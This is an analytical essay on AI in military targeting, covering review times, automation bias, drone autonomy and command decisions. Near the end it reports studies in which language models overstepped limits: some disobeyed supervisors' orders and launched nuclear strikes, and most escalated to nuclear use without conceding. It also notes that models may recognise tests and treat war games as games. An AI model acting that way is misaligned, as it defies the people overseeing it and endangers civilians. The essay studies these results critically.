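| Targets a day | Basis for the number | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Time per target, 200 reviewers |
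|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | 13,000 in the first month, taken as 30 days (O'Connor) | 28 minutes | 4 hours 37 minutes |
| 500 | 5,500 in the first 11 days (Harding) | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | The first 24 hours (Bloomberg) | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5,000 | Maven's capacity with language models (GZERO Media) | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |

These estimated times could be too long or too short. If two people must check each target independently, or if reviewers reject half of what they see, the times fall by half. But staff had time to prepare the first day's targets in advance. Spreading that review over the 48 hours before the attack would double the 12 minutes to 24, and some sites had been on American lists for years.

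So the pace of the Iran war alone did not reduce review to seconds, even with a small staff, but it would have left little time for a difficult case, such as finding recent images of a walled compound and working out who uses it. The last row is more concerning because Maven could propose targets about ten times as fast as American forces struck them in the first 11 days. If the military bought enough missiles to keep up, it would have to hire many more reviewers or accept much shorter reviews.

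By the same arithmetic, the haste in Gaza may have been avoidable. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 20 reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in 31 days. Israel may have lacked qualified staff or wanted the targets sooner, and locating each person would have taken additional work. But if the officers' account is right, the army chose to make the checks so short and was not forced to by the size of the list.

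### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

A 12-minute review is useful only if the reviewer uses the time to question the proposal. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, for this bias. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

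Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

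Across all those rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right, cadets followed it to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases, or about one in twelve, and the public in 18.2 percent. These estimates are adjusted for skill at the task, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was not (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the public's answers. Kahn and her colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. That seems fair if the description is accurate, but the same trust could make an officer less likely to question a well-tested system when it proposes a school as a target.

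The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The study reports it in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, far above the rates for automation bias, but these figures are probably much too high. The paper describes the comparison as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds included AI advice. That gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the comparison, so the comparison seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. The count of automation bias does not have this problem, because it requires the participant to switch to a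 wrong answer.

The experiment was also easier than real targeting because participants made up their own minds before they saw the AI's input, whereas a reviewer using Maven starts with the machine's proposal. The cadets were volunteers in a classroom exercise, with no fatigue and no lives at risk. The test could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it.

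In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events, compared with 59 percent for students whose aid failed to announce those events. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving Maven could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, though there would be fewer of them. A 2024 study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, which supplied the public sample for the West Point comparison, found the bias strongest in people who knew a little about AI and weaker in those who knew a lot.

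### Two missiles and three airmen

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

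The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had about three times as long as the alleged check in Gaza took, but they had little to check the computer's classification against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Tornado's identification signal had not reached them.

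In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The crews' trust came partly from their training, so the shootdowns were not a purely psychological failure. Kahn and her colleagues similarly argue that when an organization's official procedures require staff to trust targeting software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization rather than with an individual's bias.

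People can also go wrong by overruling a machine. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. On either account, better use of the system might have saved the passengers. A rule telling officers to distrust computers would have helped the Tornado, but it would not have made the Vincennes disaster less likely.

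### Can training, better software and more time make the review real?

Defenders of these systems reply that armies can fix careless approval by training reviewers, designing software that encourages doubt and allowing more time for difficult cases.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people resist wrong advice from AI. The West Point cadets resisted it better than the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater knowledge of AI and skill at the task. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to military training, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference. Other traits of people who go to West Point could explain it. An experiment that trained half of a group of serving targeting officers would be much more convincing.

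Kahn and her colleagues cite research on software design outside the military, in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. This suggests that a reviewer should see a recent image of the building and record what it appears to be before seeing Maven's label, which would also make the work more like the West Point test, where people answered first.

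After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Staff also began to use more public information about civilian activity around targets, and they now follow stricter procedures when reviewing old targets before a strike. These changes address the failures that investigators reported, but nobody has published evidence that they reduce mistakes. Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's main databases. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings, and new ones will do little good if that continues.

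The case for giving reviewers more time rests mainly on common sense and on incidents such as the Tornado's loss. The West Point test did not compare short reviews with long ones. Longer reviews would also reduce the speed that the military bought the software to gain. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI leaves less time to intervene.

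Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, puts less weight on the moment of approval. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", since a military that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse. Records of strikes in Somalia show how hard it is for outsiders to make that assessment. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven had reduced harm there. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 25 civilian deaths in 64 alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and at least 79 in 153 such strikes in the two years after (Bot Mutiny, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

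Deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. This does not show that AI was to blame, because President Trump had shortly beforehand designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the standard for strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the looser standard, but the record does not support the claim that AI made the strikes safer.

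### What the revised US doctrine would change

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance its staffs follow to select and approve targets. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. The revision allows wider use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

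Some commentators have already gone beyond the doctrine's wording. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* describes the doctrine as moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives a more limited account of Bloomberg's findings. It reports that people still initiate action under the current rules. The doctrine raises the possibility of later moving to systems in which AI initiates action under human control, and suggests that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which serves the Pentagon's top officers, said the changes followed several years of study.

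On that account, the doctrine gives AI a larger part in proposing targets now and leaves open the possibility of something closer to level 4, where software runs targeting across a campaign. If AI initiated strikes and a person could only stop them, the human would move from in the loop to on the loop. An attack would then go ahead if the reviewer did nothing, whereas now it needs the reviewer's approval. That would make errors of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test, more dangerous. The Pentagon has not published the revised text, so outsiders cannot check what conditions, if any, it sets for making the change.

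## Why would a military remove the human, and what holds it back?

The revised US doctrine reportedly cites two pressures: faster wars and rivals' progress in AI. The war in Ukraine has shown three more: jamming, a shortage of soldiers and attacks by more drones than a crew can handle. An army can relieve most of these pressures by automating its drones' flight and leaving the choice of target to a person. Ukraine was roughly at this stage in March 2026, when KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv, described military AI there as still mainly human-in-the-loop.

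### Jamming

A piloted drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is low, far from its operator and close to the enemy's equipment, so the operator tends to lose the video in the last seconds of the attack.

According to the military newsletter Trench Art, terminal guidance has largely solved this problem for Ukraine, which began fitting it to short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front in 2026. Russia's version is just as common. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how it works on the Molniya, the cheap drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike. The operator locks on to a target, and if the signal fails, the software keeps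 following whatever moving object stands out from the background. The software cannot tell whether that object is a tank or a bus, but the operator looked at the target before locking on.

Jamming takes the decision away from people only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target. This is more likely on long flights, and it seems to be why Russia built the V2U, a small attack drone that searches for targets with its own camera. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-phone modems in the V2Us they examined in June and July 2025, but they found no means of communication in those from October and November, so nobody could jam those drones or call them off.

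Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Part of her evidence is a report from May 2025 that seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator could have directed some of this. The later wreckage without modems is better evidence that nobody was steering, but it reveals little about how well the software chose targets.

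Militaries can also lose their links without jamming. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite service, which made it harder for them to hit supply lines far behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. An army that depends on someone else's satellites has one more reason to want weapons that can operate without them.

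### Ten seconds per target

Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones now reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. At 600 kilometres an hour, a drone comes about 1.7 kilometres closer if an operator takes ten seconds to approve an interception. Defenders can accept that delay if radar picked up the drone 50 kilometres away, but a ship's crew can't when a missile is seconds from impact.

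Large raids are the harder problem. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that a person can deal with only so many targets a minute, and an attacker can send more than that. Suppose 64 drones are approaching and the defenders have 64 interceptors that fly themselves. One operator spends ten seconds on each interceptor, checking its target and ordering the attack. The last order goes out after 10 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time a drone at 600 kilometres an hour has flown about 107 kilometres.

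This argument supports adding operators as much as removing them. Three people can approve all 64 interceptions in time if the raid is five minutes away, but it takes eleven if there is only one minute of warning. They don't have to be near the front. The Kyiv Independent reported that more than ten Ukrainian manufacturers have made interceptors that pilots can fly from other cities or from abroad. A country could in principle keep a national pool of approvers and assign them to wherever the raid is, as long as the connections hold.

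The other solution is to let each approval cover more targets. The developers of one counter-drone system advertise an "Engage All" mode that cuts manual intervention by up to 98 percent during a swarm attack, according to iHLS's *An AI-Powered Shield Designed for the Drone-Swarm Era*. A 98 percent cut would reduce the 640 seconds in the example to about 13, or a fifth of a second per drone. That is too little time to judge each target, so the operator is making a single decision that everything in that part of the sky is hostile. This may be sensible over a front line at night but reckless near an airport.

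Some manufacturers let the customer choose whether a human must approve an attack. The Bird of Prey interceptor prompts its operator for permission to attack, but Airbus (2026) says that, depending on the setup, it can also proceed if the operator "does not intervene". A customer can thus move the human from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting.

Ukraine has so far kept the requirement for human permission to attack. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, announced an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process (this is not its hit rate). The remaining 5 percent is the operator's decision to attack. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that an operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage, after which the drone flies to it, recognises it and attacks. DroneXL (2026) adds that the system cannot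 launch by itself.

Some Ukrainians expect to give that up as well. DroneXL (2026) reported that Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister who now chairs the expert council of a drone unit, has described walls of interceptors that would launch on radar detection, without pilots. He admitted the idea resembles science fiction but said preparations had begun. This would still be level 1, stopping incoming munitions.

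### Too few soldiers

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its defence minister, Fedorov, has raised the possibility of recruiting more foreigners, according to Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*. Such a shortage is one reason to replace soldiers with machines, and protecting soldiers is another. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, promises in *Autonomous Warfare* to substitute machines "for our troops in harm's way".

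Both are good reasons to use uncrewed weapons, but weak reasons to stop requiring a human to approve attacks. A pilot in Lviv is equally safe whether or not someone has to approve the drone's attack. Removing the approval also saves little labour, because a typical Ukrainian drone strike involves three to six people and only one of them decides to attack.

Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports Ukraine's own count of 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. If approving each strike took one minute, the work would take 37 hours a day, which four people could do in ten-hour shifts. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, approving every attempt would take about 37 people. The real number would be much higher, because these people would have to be spread along a very long front and attacks come in bursts, but it would still be tiny compared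 with the size of the army.

Armies are short of drone pilots. Defence Blog's *Israel’s Aeronautics solves the operator shortage problem* describes a system that would let two people supervise ten surveillance drones, instead of the ten operators older practice would need. Ukrainian developers are doing something similar with interceptors, and Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* describes one operator controlling several as the most realistic scenario for the near future.

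The danger comes later, as each operator is given more drones. An operator with five drones can look at each target, but with 50, the same operator faces the 640-second problem again. The main constraint is then the operator's attention rather than the number of pilots.

### The fear of going second

A military may also remove the human because it expects its opponent to. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned that his country had less than two years to master AI-powered drones before autonomous weapons made the battlefield "totally ruthless". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported his warning, set the deadline at 2027, and noted that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit a moving truck. The deadline is now weeks away, but people still approve most attacks.

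American officials make the same argument. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that the country needed drone swarms, and the means to defeat them, "ahead of our adversary", DefenseScoop reported. Marks, a witness before the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited Russia's dedicated drone command as a reason for the United States to reorganise too. According to The Cipher Brief, the United States declined to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons because it wanted to keep its technological lead over China and Russia.

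Unlike the other pressures, fear of a rival's drone swarm can push a military toward autonomy even if autonomy brings no advantage. Jamming harms an army that ignores it, whereas this fear depends on what the rival is believed to have. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one. A foreign planner who believed the company's claims would still have had a reason to develop autonomous weapons faster.

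In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentives to deploy them will push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilians. Her concern is reasonable, but so far the incentives have produced far more terminal guidance than independent target selection, mostly for military reasons.

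### When half the targets are wrong

In the previous section's example, software searching a town of 100,000 adults flagged more civilians than fighters. Human reviewers had a chance to correct those mistakes, but a weapon with no human in the loop attacks whatever the software flags.

Suppose an area holds 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and the software detects 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians. It would flag 19 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. About half the people it flags would be civilians, even though most people would call the system 95 or 98 percent accurate, because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1.

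The result depends on the error rate and on who is in the area:

| Area | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fighters, 980 civilians | 2% | 19 | About 20 | About half |
| 20 fighters, 980 civilians | 0.1% | 19 | About 1 | About 1 in 20 |
| 20 fighters, no civilians | 2% | 19 | 0 | None |
| The fighters have left, 1,000 civilians | 2% | 0 | 20 | All |

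If *e* is the rate at which the software wrongly flags civilians and *C* is the number of civilians, the share of correct targets in the first three rows is 19 / (19 + *eC*). Reducing *e* or *C* by the same factor therefore has the same effect. To make nine targets in ten correct, a military can cut the error rate from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, or use the same software where there are about 105 civilians instead of 980. Choosing a different place is usually much easier than improving the software ninefold.

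The last row is the one I would worry about most as a commander, since the software gives no warning that the fighters have gone. It simply finds 20 targets, as a busy day might produce. -

Error rates also change with conditions. Software that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of civilians in summer test images may do much worse in snow, in smoke or at dusk. If the rate rises to 2 percent, the area moves from the second row of the table to the first without anyone noticing. Bondar calls reliable recognition in changing conditions one of the central challenges of battlefield AI. Kronshtadt sells a system for retraining a drone's software near the front with images from the customer's own flights.

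Decoys give a military reasons both to remove the human and to keep one. CSIS found that recognition software could detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that it needed constant new data as the enemy adapted. A pilot who wastes a drone on a dummy tank can warn the next pilot, whereas drones running the same software will all mistake that dummy for a real tank until someone updates them.

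Interceptors have similar trouble even though their targets are machines. Marc Lange, a defence-technology writer who says he tests such products, claims that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few or no target drones because the sensors and software "tend to fool themselves or simply glitch" (Lange, 2026). He offers no data, and he was promoting his own series on the subject. But Ukraine does rely on large numbers of human interceptor crews. By late February 2026, these crews were destroying about one in three of the Russian drones that Ukraine shot down, according to *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

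### Why commanders want to keep the decision

The software must also avoid flagging friendly soldiers. Russian and Ukrainian troops use much of the same Soviet-designed equipment, and recognition software has already mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. A commander who releases drones that attack anything moving in an area must keep friendly troops out of it until the last drone has landed or exploded. If an opportunity to advance through that area appears ten minutes later, the troops cannot safely take it while drones are still active.

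Commanders also lose information. Fedorov said that drone video had confirmed all the 2025 strikes. A drone with no link sends no video, so the unit doesn't learn what it hit, whether to attack again or why the software failed. The crew in the alleged "Terminator mode" test had to send piloted drones to find out. Valle (2026) similarly wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a June article in the Norwegian technology magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

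Legal exposure gives officers a personal reason to be cautious. If a weapon with no pilot hits the wrong target, investigators can't ask a pilot what he or she saw, so attention turns to whoever chose the area and ordered the launch. In the United States, a senior official must also approve most such weapons, so that decision can be traced to a particular person.

This restraint is weaker elsewhere. Despite its ban, Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* This could leave an officer unsure which rule applies. In Russia, a draft AI law that the government published in March 2026 exempts defence and security altogether, according to Bondar.

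For a country fighting to survive, the need to win can outweigh these restraints. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Ukraine has faced such a threat since 2022, yet its army still usually has a person confirm the target, which suggests that it sees some military value in doing so.

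### Ways to keep a person connected

A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, reduces the explosive charge and limits flight time, so it suits short missions better than deep ones. Both armies also relay signals through other drones. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that operators look for brief gaps in the jamming, and that larger "motherships" increasingly carry small drones towards their targets.

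Russia seems to be developing two versions of its Molniya drone as alternative answers to jamming. One has no operator link, and Ukraine first shot it down over Zaporizhzhia on 9 July 2026. Russia is also testing a fibre-optic version, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser warned in Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road*. The fibre-optic version still needs a pilot, so Russia would have little use for it if the aim were to remove the pilot. Russia may choose whichever version is cheaper or more accurate.

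None of the alternatives works everywhere. A cable can snag or break, a relay drone is itself a target, and satellite service depends on whoever owns the satellites. They work worst on long flights over enemy territory, so the case for letting software choose is strongest there.

### Sea, sky and the emptied front

The pressures to remove the human and the restraints against it vary by military task. Air defence has the least time and the most targets, and an incoming attack drone has nobody aboard. Ukraine's airspace has been closed to civilian flights since 2022, which removes most of the innocent aircraft that a defender could hit. Defenders who wrongly assume that every aircraft is hostile can shoot down friendly or civilian ones, as happened with the Tornado and the Iranian airliner.

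At sea, civilians are few and far apart, and a warship is large and hard to confuse with a fishing boat at close range. Merchant ships are the main difficulty, especially in busy straits. A search area in the open ocean could resemble the third row of the table, while one outside a major port would be closer to the first.

Parts of the Ukrainian front have emptied because drones attack almost anything that moves there. With few civilians left, jamming everywhere and soldiers in constant danger, these areas offer the strongest case for delegating attacks on people (level 3). But a commander who believes an area is empty can be wrong. Euromaidan Press reports that a Russian drone killed a 57-year-old hospital worker on a road in Kharkiv region. The victim was the last resident of the border village of Tokarivka Druha, which a map might well have marked as deserted.

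In a city, almost every consideration favors keeping the human. Civilians greatly outnumber fighters and may be dressed the same way, so the attacker makes more mistakes. The attacker also gains less from speed, because a building chosen as a target doesn't move. Militaries with other options therefore have good reason to delegate in cities last. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows, though, that these reasons don't restrain an attacker who doesn't mind hitting civilian objects.

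### What the great powers have committed to

The United States has made the largest public commitment. In April 2026, its Southern Command, which covers Latin America, announced its own autonomous warfare command (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. Including all other spending on drones and defences against them, the requested total was nearly $74 billion.

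On 30 September Hegseth announced a national Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the memo.

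The command's stated mission is to build affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers. These could be piloted drones, autonomous ones or both, so the command's name does not mean the military has decided to remove people from attacks. But the command creates officers, careers and budgets that depend on autonomy, and such organisations rarely argue for less of what they do. It also makes a shortage of operators more likely, and a force that buys drones faster than it trains pilots will need software to do some of the pilots' work.

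Russia has moved earlier and with more combat experience. It founded Rubicon, an elite drone unit that also trains other units, in August 2024, and formally established its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025. Bondar describes a system in which volunteers build cheap weapons in garages and the state mass-produces the ones that work. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and only 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. The Molniya, Russia's most common AI weapon, has simple terminal guidance, and a person still chooses its target. The V2U, Russia's most autonomous AI weapon, appears to be rarer.

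Much less is public about China. Its 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and its military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. The parade showed that these weapons, or at least their outer shells, exist, but not whether a person must approve their attacks. Outsiders know more about Russia's software largely because Ukrainians have recovered it from wreckage, but China is not fighting a war that would leave wreckage to examine. American claims about how far China will delegate attack decisions to machines therefore rest mostly on inference.

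## Would states let AI take command or nuclear decisions?

Most of the drones and missiles described so far carry out decisions at levels 1 to 3. Levels 4 and 5 cover the work of generals and heads of government: running a campaign, starting or widening a war, and using nuclear weapons.

### What a commander decides

Suppose a general has three brigades to defend a river town. Software can already find the enemy vehicles across the river and rank them as targets. The general also has to know why the town matters, since delaying the enemy for a week and stopping them for good need different plans. Only one brigade can have the air defences, so the other two will lose more soldiers, and someone has to judge how many lives the town is worth. The general must also know when to stop. Destroying the bridges behind the enemy may win the battle, but it may also trap an army that was about to withdraw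 and push its government to escalate.

A computer can estimate the losses under each plan, but how many losses to accept depends on what the government wants from the war. At level 4, people could decide that once and leave the rest to software. A general might order the software to hold a town, lose no more than 200 soldiers and never strike across the border, and it would then choose targets and assign weapons for weeks. This is like drawing a square on a map for a drone, but far more could happen in those weeks that the general did not foresee.

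### What AI does in headquarters

The main American programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services and of key allies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes its three parts as "sense, make sense, and act". AI is used mostly in the second, to sort and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster. Contractors also sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes whole kill chains. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the programme and measure progress, so an automated headquarters was evidently still some way off.

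Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, list planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work as the Pentagon's priorities for AI. They say nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat", although work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. But in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He was talking about analysing large streams of data, not launching weapons.

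The Pentagon also plans to link nuclear command and control to the same network. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that badly configured software for conventional operations could then cause an accident with nuclear weapons.

None of these accounts describes AI setting the aims of a campaign or ordering forces into battle by itself. But a headquarters could gradually reach level 4 without anyone deciding that it should. If a commander accepts the software's plan every morning for a month, automation bias can make the approval as meaningless as a 20-second check of a target.

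### Language models in nuclear war games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested how language models behave when they have to make such decisions themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

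In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield. (King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for nuclear threats, which makes the result sound milder.) All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear options that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

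Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the scenario may explain some of the difference.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

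Part of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent comes from how nuclear strikes were counted. Payne's study counted a game as nuclear if it included even one strike, and the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap must come from the models, the scenarios and the way a crisis builds from turn to turn.

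In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game against an opponent that could not strike back. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it did not mention civilians. Five models launched in nearly every condition. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

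GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and its record shows how much the set-up matters:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state and pick one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional superpower over many turns | 17% of games (tactical) |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with limited time | Every game (tactical) |
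| Touchent | Make the last move against a side that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

These results follow earlier ones. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated at first and that most showed rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

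### What a simulated crisis can show

These experiments cannot predict how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne told some leaders in the prompts that an opportunity might not come again and described one leader as unpredictable, which encouraged some of the recklessness that followed. Jensen and his colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a human comparison group, which would have made the results more informative. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, and they may treat a war game as a game. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic simulation, because several refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

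The experiments are much better evidence that the advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a new order each time. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A headquarters that asked only once might never learn about the other answers. Asking several times would expose the disagreement but would not show which answer was right. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

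### The Soviet dead hand

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear decision. It used no AI in the modern sense. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official who operated the system.

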